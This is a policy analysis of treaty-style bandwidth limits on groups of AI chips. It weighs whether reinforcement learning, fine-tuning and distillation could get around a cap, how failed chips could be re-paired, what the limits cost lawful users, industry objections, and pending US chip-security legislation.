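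Most of that data is unnecessary. Developers usually store parameters in a 16-bit format with only eight significant bits, so a stored value changes only when training pushes it past a rounding boundary. Most adjustments in reinforcement learning are too small to do this. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts the learning rate for reinforcement learning at about a hundredth of the rate for pre-training. Jiang and colleagues found that 0.6% to 1.2% of values changed per step in six models, and about 2% in later steps of two of their runs. Their system sends the positions of the changed values and, for most of them, a mask that marks which bits to flip. The receiving groups get exactly the same model as they would by downloading all of it. For a model with 120 billion parameters, an update took 5.9 gigabytes instead of 247, even with a deliberately high change rate of 3%.

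At Lucid's cap of 125 megabytes a second, such an update takes 47 seconds. At 1 megabyte a second it takes 98 minutes, but a step in a large run can take hours. Jiang and colleagues cite a figure of 12,202 seconds for generating one step's attempts with Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. This was 87% of the step, so the whole step took almost four hours.

Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* gives an average update size of 20.3 gibibytes (21.8 gigabytes) for a 1,024-gibibyte checkpoint. Sending that update takes three minutes at Lucid's cap and six hours at 1 megabyte a second. If the groups keep generating attempts with the old version while the new one arrives, the lower cap slows a run like Kimi K2's by a factor of only about 1.6. The factor would be about 2.2 if the groups used a faster method of generating attempts that Jiang and colleagues also cite, and higher if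 a developer added groups to shorten the steps further.

As with DiLoCo, random routing wouldn't make much difference, because all the groups need the same update. Lifting the cap on incoming data so that groups could load models quickly would help the developer, because the groups that generate attempts could then receive updates at full speed. The training group would still have to send each update through its capped link, but only once, since a computer outside the group could copy it for the others.

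### Published runs over slow networks

Developers already train this way. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that volunteers around the world trained together. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger run for a commercial programming model.

| Run | Parameters | Location of the chips | Data per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| *INTELLECT-2* | 32 billion | Volunteers' machines worldwide | Whole model |
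| Ruan and colleagues | 4–14 billion | Up to four regions | About 0.2 GB for the 8-billion model |
| Cursor | 1.04 trillion | Three regions | "a handful of gigabytes" |

Ruan and colleagues used links of 1 to 10 gigabits a second, so the slowest matched Lucid's cap. Their training speed was within 8.91% of that of a single data centre with fast links. *ECHO-2* (2026) also keeps the training in one place and distributes the generation of attempts, and it lets the developer choose how outdated a worker's copy of the model may become. The method doesn't require rare expertise, since Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* explains how to send only the changed values with an open-source training library.

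Cursor's results show how much a developer can gain without pre-training a model from scratch. The company started from Kimi K2.5, a freely available model, continued its pre-training on text that was mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning. The score on Cursor's own programming test rose from 36.0 to 61.3, between Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 63.9. On Terminal-Bench, a public test, it rose from 47.3 to 61.7. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, another public test, is doubtful because Cursor measured 65.1 for Kimi K2.5 and 73.7 for its own model, but Kimi K2.5's developer had reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5. Cursor doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the extra pre-training, and the extra pre-training needs the usual heavy traffic between groups if it uses more than one.

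A link limit still restricts reinforcement learning in one respect, because the training itself has to fit inside a group. Suppose that generating attempts takes 87% of the time, as with Kimi K2, and that the same chips do all the work. One rack that only trains could then keep about seven others busy:

87 ÷ 13 ≈ 6.7

To use hundreds of racks on one model, a developer would need many training racks that rarely synchronise, which causes losses. But even eight racks are eight times what the limit was meant to allow.

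### Fine-tuning a small share of the parameters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Most parameters belong to large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix with *d* rows and *d* columns, the addition is the product of two thin matrices, one with *r* columns and the other with *r* rows. The developer trains 2*dr* numbers instead of *d*². With Llama 3.1's width of 16,384 and an *r* of 16, chosen here for illustration, the share is

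2 × 16 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 0.2%.

The gradient then shrinks from 810 gigabytes to about 1.6. Groups could exchange it in 13 seconds at Lucid's cap, compared with about six seconds for an ordinary training step. Even if the groups synchronised at every step, fine-tuning would still run about half as fast as it would without the cap.

LoRA also avoids the memory limit that keeps a rack from training the largest models it can serve. The parameters LoRA leaves unchanged need no gradients or running averages, so the rack could fine-tune such a model if the activations fit in the remaining memory. It is less clear how much capability this would add. Sarbakysh and Moskvin name LoRA as a possible gap in link limits and recommend testing it, but give no measurements.

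### Distillation and separate specialists

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from the answers of an existing one (the teacher). If the student reads only text, the traffic looks like ordinary service. At Lucid's rate, a rack training a student with 37 billion active parameters would read about 1.3 million tokens (2.6 megabytes) a second. About 13 racks running Lucid's example model could produce that much text. A cap would prevent a richer form of distillation, in which the teacher sends its probability for every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens and two bytes for each probability, Lucid's cap would let through the probabilities for fewer than 500 tokens of text a second. The teacher could get around this by sending probabilities for only the few most likely tokens.

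A developer could also train a different specialist model in each group, such as one for programming and one for biology, without the groups communicating during training. Combining the specialists into one model afterwards would take a single transfer from each group. Transferring a trillion parameters at one byte each takes about two hours at Lucid's cap, or 12 days at 1 megabyte a second. The developer could instead keep the specialists separate and send each question to the right one. Random routing would interfere with this, because a programming question might go to the biology model.

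Lucid Computing considers both methods a possible future threat, but says that no published way of combining many small models matches the quality of pre-training one large model. Distillation also mainly passes on what the teacher model can already do. For now, these methods seem to threaten a link limit less than reinforcement learning does.

### Is it enough to limit pre-training?

Lucid Computing's design targets only the pre-training of larger models, so it leaves fine-tuning and reinforcement learning inside one rack to a later phase, in which inspectors would re-run samples of the work. Splitting the problem this way is reasonable, but the published runs contradict Lucid's claim that the cap and the router would keep reinforcement learning from running efficiently across several racks.

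The value of a limit on pre-training depends partly on whether post-training can take a model beyond what it learned in pre-training. Some researchers think that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally. In that case, pre-training would set a ceiling, and limiting it would eventually limit what post-training can achieve. Cursor found evidence against a strict ceiling. During its run, the model improved both on average and on the best of several attempts, which suggests that it learned to solve new problems. This is one company's result, mostly on its own tests.

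Another of Cursor's experiments supports limiting pre-training. The company gave versions of a 30-billion-parameter model three amounts of extra pre-training, then identical reinforcement learning. The versions that were better at predicting code before reinforcement learning also earned higher rewards after it. Better pre-training seems to make later training more productive, so a developer who can't pre-train larger models also loses some of the benefit of post-training.

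But a link limit would come too late to stop developers from getting strong models to build on. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and many are free to download. Their draft therefore sets a separate ceiling on post-training, which a single rack could exceed in 4 to 19 days. A link limit can delay larger models, but it can't enforce that ceiling. Inspectors would need evidence of what the chips inside each group are computing, such as records that a trusted facility can check.

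## Who may re-pair chips after a failure or a move?

Re-pairing means changing which chips belong to a fixed set. It is necessary because chips break and owners sell or move them. A group of 72 chips probably needs two or three chips replaced a year because of faults, which is rare enough for a treaty to ration the changes. The treaty would have to do so, because an owner who could re-pair chips freely could carry a training run from group to group. Researchers have published very little on re-pairing AI chips. The main ideas come from proposals for firmware updates and operating licences, and applying them to lists of which chips belong to a set is inference.

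Re-pairing is mostly a problem when the lock is inside the chip. If the cap is on a group's uplink instead, a technician can swap a server in that group without a signature, though inspectors may have to renew a seal.

### How often does a group lose a chip?

The best-known record is Meta's. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), training on about 16,000 GPUs stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. For 72 GPUs over a year, that is

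419 × (365 ÷ 54) × (72 ÷ 16,000) ≈ 13 interruptions.

GPU problems caused 268 of the 419, or 64%. (The paper's own figure is 58.7%, because its table lists 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total instead of 35.3%.)

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, give newer figures from Meta. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. At eight GPUs per server, the two records compare as follows:

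| Interruptions a year for 72 GPUs | Llama 3 | Later job |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 13 | 7.6 |
| Hardware of any kind | 10 | 5.9 |
| Faults clearly in the GPU | 8 | 2.4 |

The 2.4 figure could be too high or too low. It leaves out faults in PCIe devices, some of which were GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues also report a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, which is nearly three times as many failures per chip.

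Many faults don't require a new chip. *Leto* (2026) separates faults that a restart fixes from those that need a reset, a repair or a replacement. An uncorrectable memory error, for example, can end a program but leave the GPU usable. In 19 large jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In ByteDance's records, reproduced in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), only 2.0% of faults are attributed to a GPU dropping out of its server. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM figure of 2–5% hardware failures a month, many of which the vendor had to repair. If the percentage refers to servers, a cluster of nine servers and 72 GPUs would have about two to five failures a year.

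None of these sources reports how many chips operators replaced permanently, so two or three a year is a planning figure, not a measurement. The figure could also rise. Memory was the largest single cause of interruptions in Meta's later job, and *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s, possibly because H100s have more memory.

The membership list includes only chips, so replacing a faulty switch needn't change it. This helps because *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) traces most of its NVLink faults to switches. But a GB300 tray holds four GPUs, so replacing a whole tray changes four members at once.

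### Spare chips and cloud customers

Operators deal with failures by keeping spares. The developers of K2, an openly documented language model, trained it on 60 servers and kept four spares. According to *LLM360 K2* (2025), hardware problems came up almost every week, and each time the team swapped in a spare and restarted from the last saved copy. At Meta, finding a replacement through the company's private cloud can take up to five minutes, so Salpekar and colleagues recommend keeping a few GPUs on standby. In *AutoClusters* (2026), Mandava claims that the cloud company Crusoe replaces failed servers in under five minutes.

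Software handles most of the recovery from failures. The Llama 3 training run needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days. A treaty authority that took days to approve each replacement would be a big change.

NVIDIA's *Break-Fix Architecture* describes the usual cycle, in which the operator takes a faulty machine out of service, repairs it and returns it. A repaired chip that returns to its old group needs no re-pairing. An owner who waited for repairs would therefore need two or three changes a year per group, while one who wanted a substitute after every hardware fault would need about six. A data centre with 2,800 groups would need roughly 18 to 45 changes a day.

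Cloud providers also move customers between machines. Google Cloud's *Manage AI-optimized GKE clusters* explains that a running job can't move to another GPU machine without stopping, so maintenance ends the work on that machine and the system tries to restart it. The job can restart in a different group of chips without changing either group's members, so no chip's permissions have to change. A provider can also rent out part of a group. *COMPASS-ABS* (2026), a paper on sharing GPU clusters, already assumes that all the GPUs in one instance are in the same NVLink domain.

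Google's TPU pods show how fast groups of chips could change if nothing prevented it. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes pods of 9,216 chips in 144 cubes of 64. Optical switches with tiny mirrors can connect cubes from anywhere in the pod, and the mirrors move in milliseconds. When the pod runs four jobs of 2,048 chips each, 16 cubes are left as spares. If each cube were a fixed set, only the lock would stop the owner from joining the cubes.

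### Who could approve a change?

To replace one chip, the authority has to sign a new list and the owner has to load it onto every chip in the group. The chips must then refuse the old list, or the owner could switch back and forth between the two. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) solves the same problem for operating licences by numbering them, so that each chip accepts only a licence with a higher number than any it has already used.

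OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* is a useful precedent from an open design for security chips. It offers three arrangements: the chip's maker approves the next owner, the current owner does, or the owner is fixed permanently. Under a treaty, the current owner can't be the one to approve re-pairing, because the limit is meant to restrain that owner. A permanently fixed set of chips would shrink with every failure. The maker or another outside authority would therefore have to approve re-pairing, unless the spares are already on the list. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

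| Method | Delay | Who gains power | Works without internet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spares paired in advance | Minutes | Nobody new | Yes |
| Manufacturer's signature | Minutes to a day | The manufacturer and its government | Yes, if someone carries in the signed list |
| Quorum of treaty parties | Minutes if automatic, otherwise days | Any bloc that can withhold a quorum | Yes, in the same way |
| Time-limited licences | Up to one licence period | The issuer, over every running chip | Yes, but each chip needs new files regularly |
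| On-site inspection | Hours with resident inspectors, otherwise days or weeks | The inspectors' governments | Yes |

Spares paired in advance are the simplest solution. The original list would include, say, four chips that the group doesn't normally use. They have to count towards the size limit, because the owner could switch them all on. If faults are independent and average 2.4 a year, four spares would last a group through the year with about 90% probability. But groups can't share these spares, so 2,800 groups with four each would have 11,200 idle chips, whereas a common pool would use only about 550 in an average month.

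The manufacturer could approve changes quickly, since it already has a record of every chip's public key. Petrie thinks manufacturers shouldn't decide on licences, because they have a conflict of interest (refusing a customer is bad publicity, for instance), but that they could distribute the licences a regulator approves. A manufacturer may also have an interest in refusing changes. Apple, for example, has matched some iPhone parts to individual phones in software, so that a phone may show warnings or lose functions if an independent repairer installs a different part. Oregon passed a law against this practice, known as parts pairing, in 2024. A maker of AI chips could similarly refuse to pair second-hand chips, and its government could order it not to pair a rival country's chips.

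Requiring a quorum to sign changes to membership lists would spread this power. Petrie and colleagues propose such a rule for flexHEG's firmware, with signatures needed from *k* of *n* parties. Any *n* − *k* + 1 parties could then block a change, so three could do so if five of seven had to sign. If a treaty between two rivals required both signatures, either could refuse every repair and let the other's groups shrink by about 3% of their chips a year, or up to 13% if each fault took a whole tray of four out of service. To avoid delays and disputes, each party's computer could automatically sign any request that met agreed rules. Petrie and colleagues would also let each update change who may sign and how many signatures are necessary, so the parties would have to protect the signing rule as carefully as the size limit.

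Licences give their issuer much more power. In Petrie's design, a licence is a small signed file that lets one chip run for a set number of clock cycles. His example licence of 10¹⁵ cycles would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. When the cycles run out, the chip stops until it receives another licence. CNAS (2024) notes that some companies already use hardware licences of this kind. A licence could also name the chip's group, so a change of group would take effect at the next renewal.

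An issuer of licences can shut down a whole data centre by issuing no new ones, whereas with the other methods a refusal only prevents a change and the group keeps running. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, for example two-thirds of them. Licensing works for chips with no internet connection, because the owner can collect the chips' identity numbers and email a request from another computer. Petrie and colleagues also suggest using a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, to bring licences in without letting anything out.

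Inspectors could check and approve each swap on site. At half an hour per swap, two inspectors working together could handle 18 swaps in nine hours, so a large data centre could have a resident team. A small site would have to wait for a visit. Petrie and colleagues expect operators to be able to swap chips as they do now if each chip has its own enclosure, but they warn that putting several GPUs in one enclosure would complicate repairs.

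The acceptable delay depends on whether the group can run without the missing chips. Suppose each of the 5.9 hardware faults a year puts a tray out of service for two weeks. If the rest of the group keeps running, the owner loses about 1.3% of the group's capacity. If the model needs every tray, the group could be idle for up to 83 days a year. Slow approval therefore works much better when each group has spares for immediate repairs.

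### Rotating the members

A size limit can hold at every moment and still fail over a month. Suppose chips work in one group for a while and then join another, bringing their results with them in memory. No group ever has more than 72 chips, but the groups exchange data that their slow connections wouldn't have let through. The equivalent data rate for a group is

chips moved × memory per chip ÷ time between moves.

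A GB200 rack has 13.5 terabytes of GPU memory, or about 188 gigabytes per chip:

| Chips that join a group | Equivalent data rate |
|---|---|
| Three a year | 18 kB/s |
| One a day | 2.2 MB/s |
| 72 a month | 5.2 MB/s |
| 72 an hour | 3,750 MB/s |

Replacing broken chips adds less bandwidth than even the strictest caps discussed earlier allow (100 to 125 kilobytes a second). Rotating chips hourly would add 30 times Lucid Computing's cap of 125 megabytes a second. These are upper estimates of what GPU memory can carry, because a chip also needs time to load and unload the data. They are also inferred, since nobody seems to have tested training by rotation.

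Rotating chips helps the owner only if the chips bring data with them. If each new chip's memory were empty, the group would still have only 72 chips' worth of computing power and no outside data to combine with its own. The lock could therefore make a chip erase its memory before it accepts a new list. The tray's ordinary memory and any storage drives would have to be empty too. Someone could also move data by carrying a drive to another rack without re-pairing any chips, which is a reason to seal the drives.

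### Quotas, waiting periods and proof of retirement

A quota is the most direct safeguard. With a limit of six new chips per group per year, the chips could carry an average of 36 kilobytes of data a second at most. If each group averages 2.4 faults a year, only about 1% of groups would exceed the limit. A data centre with 2,800 groups would then need about 30 exceptions a year, which inspectors could examine individually. But at the Llama 3 rate of eight GPU faults a year, more than two-thirds of groups would exceed the limit. The parties would have to set the quota from measured failure rates and make an exception for accidents such as a coolant leak that ruins many chips at once.

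The hardware could also limit how many times a chip can be re-paired. Petrie suggests recording used licences by burning fuses, which can't be restored, and guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. That is a problem for weekly licences, which would use 260 fuses in five years, but it could be an advantage for membership lists. If accepting a new list burned one fuse, a chip with 30 fuses could change lists only 30 times, even if the authority signed more lists. A group that replaced three chips a year would use 15 of those changes in five years.

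A waiting period is weaker by itself. If every chip had to stay in its group for 30 days, an owner could still rotate all of them monthly and move data at the 5.2 megabytes a second shown in the table. Making replacements wait would also punish honest owners whose chips fail. It would be better to let a replacement join at once and make the removed chip wait before it joins another group.

The strongest safeguard against false claims of failure is proof that the removed chip will never run again, since an owner who makes a false claim then loses a working chip. A working chip could sign a final message and burn its fuses, but a dead chip can't sign anything, and dead chips are the ones owners most need to replace. Scher and Thiergart suggest identifying chips by a private key or a physical unclonable function (tiny manufacturing differences that work like a fingerprint), and they consider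 ordinary serial numbers too easy for an adversary to defeat. Neither method can identify a chip without power, so inspectors might have to take the chip away or watch its destruction.

Licences offer another way to deal with chips that nobody can examine. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a "missing chips problem", in which a government claims to have lost chips that it has hidden. If the lock holds, refusing to renew their licences would make the hidden chips unusable. The same would apply to a chip that an owner falsely declared dead. Permanently retiring a working chip that its owner wants to sell or move would be wasteful, so it makes more sense to erase its memory and impose a waiting period.

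A public log would let others check both the authority and the owner. Chrome and Safari generally reject a website's security certificate unless it comes with proof that its issuer recorded it in public logs. Chips could likewise reject a membership list that lacks proof of being in the log, and the proof could be sent with the list to sites that have no internet connection. A manufacturer that secretly approved extra changes for a favoured customer would then leave a record. The log can't show whether a chip was broken, but it would reveal a group that replaced far more chips than similar groups did. It would also reveal how many chips each owner has and how often they fail, so governments might agree to share it only among themselves.

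## What do link limits cost lawful users?

Most lawful inference could continue under a cap of 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) a second, as long as each model fits inside one group. The largest burden would come from the random router in Lucid Computing's layout. It sends each message in a conversation to a new rack, which has to process the whole conversation again. Figures from DeepSeek suggest that a chat service would need about 50% more chips, and programming assistants that call many tools could need far more. Large scientific simulations would need a bigger group or an exemption.

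### Work that crosses group boundaries

Operators often spread one service over more chips than a group would contain. DeepSeek's report on V3 describes a unit for writing answers that has 320 GPUs in 40 servers, with the experts spread over all of them. Each token goes to eight experts in each of 58 layers, as 7,168 numbers that take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back:

58 × 8 × 7,168 × 3 bytes ≈ 10 megabytes per token

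If those experts were in other groups, Lucid's cap would let each group write only about 12 tokens a second. That would make the service useless, so all the experts have to be in one group. A GB200 rack has room for them, but an operator with older eight-GPU servers would have to ask for a group of 320 chips. A group that size could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three months at DeepSeek's training speed.

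Many operators also use separate machines for reading prompts and writing answers, because reading needs fast arithmetic and writing needs fast memory. The machine that reads the prompt has to send the other one the *key-value cache*, which stores results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them. Zhao and colleagues put its size at about 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 516 for Llama 3.1, compared with about four bytes for the text itself. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the transfer is 0.7 to 5.2 gigabytes. If links between groups are limited, both kinds of machine have to be in the same group, and the operator can no longer balance them across the whole data centre.

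A shared prompt cache keeps this state so that any machine can reuse it. Under Lucid's cap, a rack could fetch the state from outside for only about 1,800 tokens a second, even with V3's compact format. Lucid estimates that a rack can process 450,000 tokens a second from scratch. That estimate is for a different model, but the gap is so wide that fetching the state would be pointless. Exempting cache traffic from the cap would be dangerous, because a verifier can't tell an encrypted cache from an encrypted gradient.

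Long videos have to cross the boundary because users send or receive them. An hour of video at 5 megabits a second, an ordinary streaming rate, is 2.25 gigabytes. Lucid's cap could carry 200 such streams at once, but a cap of 1 megabyte a second could carry only one.

The effect on scientific computing varies more. Thousands of independent simulations, such as tests of different drug molecules, exchange almost no data. A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells, and neighbouring machines must exchange data for the cells along their borders at every step. Suppose that each rack holds a cube of 10¹¹ cells with 40 bytes of data per cell. The cube's six faces contain about 130 million cells, so the rack must send about 5.2 gigabytes at every step. If a step took one second to calculate, Lucid's cap would make the simulation about 40 times slower.

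| Work | Data crossing the boundary | At 125 MB/s | At 1 MB/s | Inside one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in several groups | 10 MB per token | 12 tokens a second | One token every 10 seconds | Normal speed |
| Handing over a 10,000-token prompt | 0.7–5.2 GB | 6–41 seconds | 12–86 minutes | Normal speed |
| One hour of video | 2.25 GB | 18 seconds | 38 minutes | Still has to cross |
| Large grid simulation | 5.2 GB per step | 41 seconds per step | 86 minutes per step | Normal speed, if it fits |

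These are calculations for single examples, and nobody has measured a production service under any of the caps.

### Reading the same conversation again

Lucid Computing's design requires that groups only answer requests, with all tools running outside. Lucid calls this the most burdensome part of the design for model developers. It expects little difficulty with text generation, embeddings or classification, especially for teams that already use standard serving software. Research would suffer more, because engineers could no longer debug a model interactively on the machine that runs it, install packages as needed, or let the model read directly from a database. Lucid thinks most of this could move outside the group with modest re-engineering, but it hasn't fully analysed the effects.

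With random routing, the next message in a conversation will rarely return to the rack that stored the earlier part, so the sender has to include the full text every time. Lucid's traffic estimate already allows for the resent text, because a rack can't take in text faster than it can read it. Lucid's claim that the cap should be "operationally invisible" may be true of the link, but the chips still have to reread the earlier text.

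DeepSeek published figures for one day of its service in February 2025 that give an idea of the cost. Users sent 608 billion tokens, and the cache already held the results for 342 billion of them, or 56%. The servers wrote 168 billion tokens. At the average speeds DeepSeek gives, reading took about 42% of server time and writing 58%. Without the cache, the servers would have had to read 608 billion tokens instead of 266 billion, or 2.3 times as many:

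0.58 + 0.42 × 2.3 ≈ 1.5

The same service would have needed about 50% more servers. The true figure could be lower, because every rack could still store text that all conversations share, such as a company's standing instructions to the model.

For assistants that use tools, the cost could be much higher. Take a task that starts with 10,000 tokens and makes 50 requests, each 2,000 tokens longer than the last. With a cache, the chips read about 108,000 tokens. Without one, they read

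50 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 2.95 million tokens,

which is 27 times as many. The task's total cost would rise by less than that, since writing the answers takes the same time as before.

Without the router, an operator could avoid this problem by keeping each conversation in one group, but the cap would have to be about 16 times lower to slow the largest training runs as much. A compromise would be to route each conversation at random, rather than each message, but a developer could then open conversations until one reached the right rack and use that one for training data.

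Random routing can also send new work to a rack that is already busy. Lucid suggests letting a rack withdraw from the pool for about 10 seconds, with a limit on how many racks can withdraw at once. It says the effect on performance needs more research.

### Idle chips and lower resale value

Demand on a data centre usually varies through the day. DeepSeek reported that its service used 278 servers at the peak of one day but 227 on average, and the company uses the spare servers at night for research and training. If a link limit meant that all 278 could only run inference, about 18% of their capacity would be idle. The owner could use some of it for work that isn't urgent, such as summarising documents overnight. The owner could also use it to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, but a treaty's drafters might not want to encourage that.

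Fixed boundaries also leave chips unused. Three models that each need 48 chips would fit exactly into 144 chips if the owner could divide the chips freely. In groups of 72, each model needs its own group, so the owner has to buy 216 chips and leave a third of them unused. Smaller models are easier to fit into groups, and an owner with many customers has more ways to use the leftover chips.

The effect on resale value is harder to estimate, because nobody has sold AI chips with such a lock. A buyer who only wanted inference might pay nearly full price for a complete group. Single chips would be worth less, since they would need an authority's approval to join another group. Where a treaty forbids large training runs, the lock prevents little that the buyer could lawfully do. The owner would lose the most when selling to a country outside the treaty, or if the treaty ended and the lock remained.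 A cap on the uplink avoids both problems, because the owner can sell the chips without it.

### Exemptions for training and science

Weather services, physics laboratories, and universities would have a good case for an exemption from a link limit. So would companies that train models too small to be a concern under the treaty but too large for one group of chips. Safety researchers may also need to train models. Nobody has published a detailed procedure for exempting these users, but earlier proposals contain parts of one.

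The simplest exemption is a temporary permit to link a larger group of chips. At the average speed of DeepSeek-V3's training, 1,000 H100s need about a month to perform 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in the draft treaty by MIRI researchers. A ten-day permit would keep the group to about a third of that, but the owner could save the model and continue training under another permit, so inspectors would have to add up the permits for each project. The inspectors who would approve mid-sized training runs under the draft treaty could issue these permits at the same time.

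Permanent users would be better off with a separate building that has resident inspectors and no link limit. If universities shared it, there would be fewer sites to inspect, but researchers would have to queue. Weather services could also use machines that are fast at the 64-bit arithmetic common in simulations but slow at the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that AI uses. They would then need no exemption, because the machines would be poor at training AI.

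Petrie and colleagues propose signed workloads for chips with built-in locks. These would work well for a weather service that runs the same program every day, but poorly for a university, where researchers constantly change their programs and would need a new signature each time.

Every exemption creates a cluster that can train AI models. The parties would have to count all the exempt chips together, because otherwise one government could give permits to 50 laboratories and ask them all to work on the same model.

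### Who would control the lock?

In August 2025, NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, rejected built-in controls. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a control which can disable a chip remotely is a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip to which the US government would have held spare keys. Researchers found flaws in it, and users distrusted it. NVIDIA prefers optional software that customers install and control.

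The objection is strongest against operating licences, because the issuer can stop a chip by not renewing its licence. It is weaker against a fixed set, because the chips can check a signed list without contacting anyone and keep computing at full speed whatever happens. A cap on the uplink gives outsiders no access to the chip. NVIDIA's firmware-signing keys are already a valuable target, but a lock would add to the risk, because the authority's key would be a second target and a faulty update could cut the links in thousands of data centres.

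Buyers abroad may worry more about the American government than about thieves. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator asked NVIDIA whether features for locating chips could give the United States access to secure systems, and NVIDIA denied that they could. Requiring signatures from several governments would partly address this concern, but China would still have to trust that a chip designed in California contained no second, secret control.

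Customers might switch to other suppliers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares chip controls with the satellite export rules he voted for in 1998, which encouraged foreign companies to sell satellites without American parts. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The comparison is fair for a limit that only one country imposes. But a treaty that also bound Chinese manufacturers would leave customers few unrestricted chips to switch to.

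Chipmakers also compete on speed. In Dark Reading's *What Using Security to Regulate AI Chips Could Look Like* (2024), the analyst Nathan Brookwood doubts that they would accept anything that slows chips or networks, and expects such limits to restrain only honest users. Competition explains why makers wouldn't add a lock voluntarily, but a law that applied to all of them would leave none at a disadvantage. Whether the limits would restrain only honest users depends on how hard the lock is to bypass.

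### Is it like copy protection?

Rohlf (2024) considers hardware controls on AI chips very similar in concept to the decades of attempts by film and music companies to stop customers from copying files on their own machines. If every chip has the same programming error, an attacker who finds it can unlock all of them cheaply. He therefore wants each chip to need its own expensive attack, for instance by giving each one a secret key that an attacker has to extract with special equipment. He also thinks the design has to be nearly perfect, because a patch is little use when the adversary owns the chips.

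CNAS cites the secure part of the iPhone as a protected system that has mostly resisted attack. Rohlf replies that a state would invest far more in unlocking AI chips than anyone has in unlocking phones.

The comparison leaves out that an unlocked cluster has to keep running for weeks in a building that inspectors may visit, whereas a film has to leak only once before anyone can copy it. Inspections help only if inspectors can recognise an unlocked chip, and a purely software attack might leave no broken seal. Rohlf's argument is therefore a good reason to put a second limit outside the chip, on the group's uplink, where the same programming error wouldn't remove it.

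### US chip-security legislation

The Chip Security Act, the main American bill on the subject, deals with smuggling and doesn't limit links. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* reports that a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026.

Such a rule would probably resemble Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered in June for the annual defence bill. It would require the Commerce Department, within a year, to mandate a "chip security mechanism" for covered AI chips that go abroad, so that the department could verify whether anyone had diverted them. The mechanism could be an inspection, a company's regular declaration or a signal that reveals the chip's location.

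The text specifies that it does not direct the department to require features that may hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It also doesn't direct the department to cover chips inside the United States. These clauses neither forbid link limits nor instruct the department to impose them. The department would later have to study stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and could require them for exports. It could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and the text's other conditions were met. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a draft postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

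Industry groups opposed even this. The US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) called the on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and other trade associations asked lawmakers to have technical experts evaluate the mechanisms before requiring them by law. Supporters such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund reply that location checks would let the government approve more exports, because it could see where the chips went.

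In Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Representative Bill Foster says NVIDIA's staff told him privately that the company could comply. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA hasn't confirmed this. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its tracking software, which had been optional for them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA still hasn't accepted a hardware lock.

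The government's costs would be small. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), by Congress's budget office (CBO), estimates them at $12 million over 2026–2031, mostly for the equivalent of ten additional staff. This figure doesn't measure the cost to chipmakers. CBO doesn't count conditions for an export licence as a mandate on companies, so the only company cost it counted was that of supplying information on request.

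By November 2026 the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Act, though The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include the Act in the final package. She cited unnamed people familiar with the talks, and Congress had not yet voted on the package.

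Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to check it before connecting. That would be much closer to the locks NVIDIA rejects, although the licence alone wouldn't limit how many chips an owner could link.

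## What happens to chips that have no link restriction?

No AI chip sold so far has a built-in link restriction, so a treaty that covered only new chips would not stop anyone from training large models on existing ones. By mid-2026 the existing chips had about as much computing power as 32 million H100s, enough for roughly a hundred frontier training runs at once. Most of them are in large data centres owned by a few companies, where governments could add external limits. Undeclared chips are the harder problem, because one per cent of the world's computing power would be enough to complete a secret frontier run in three months.

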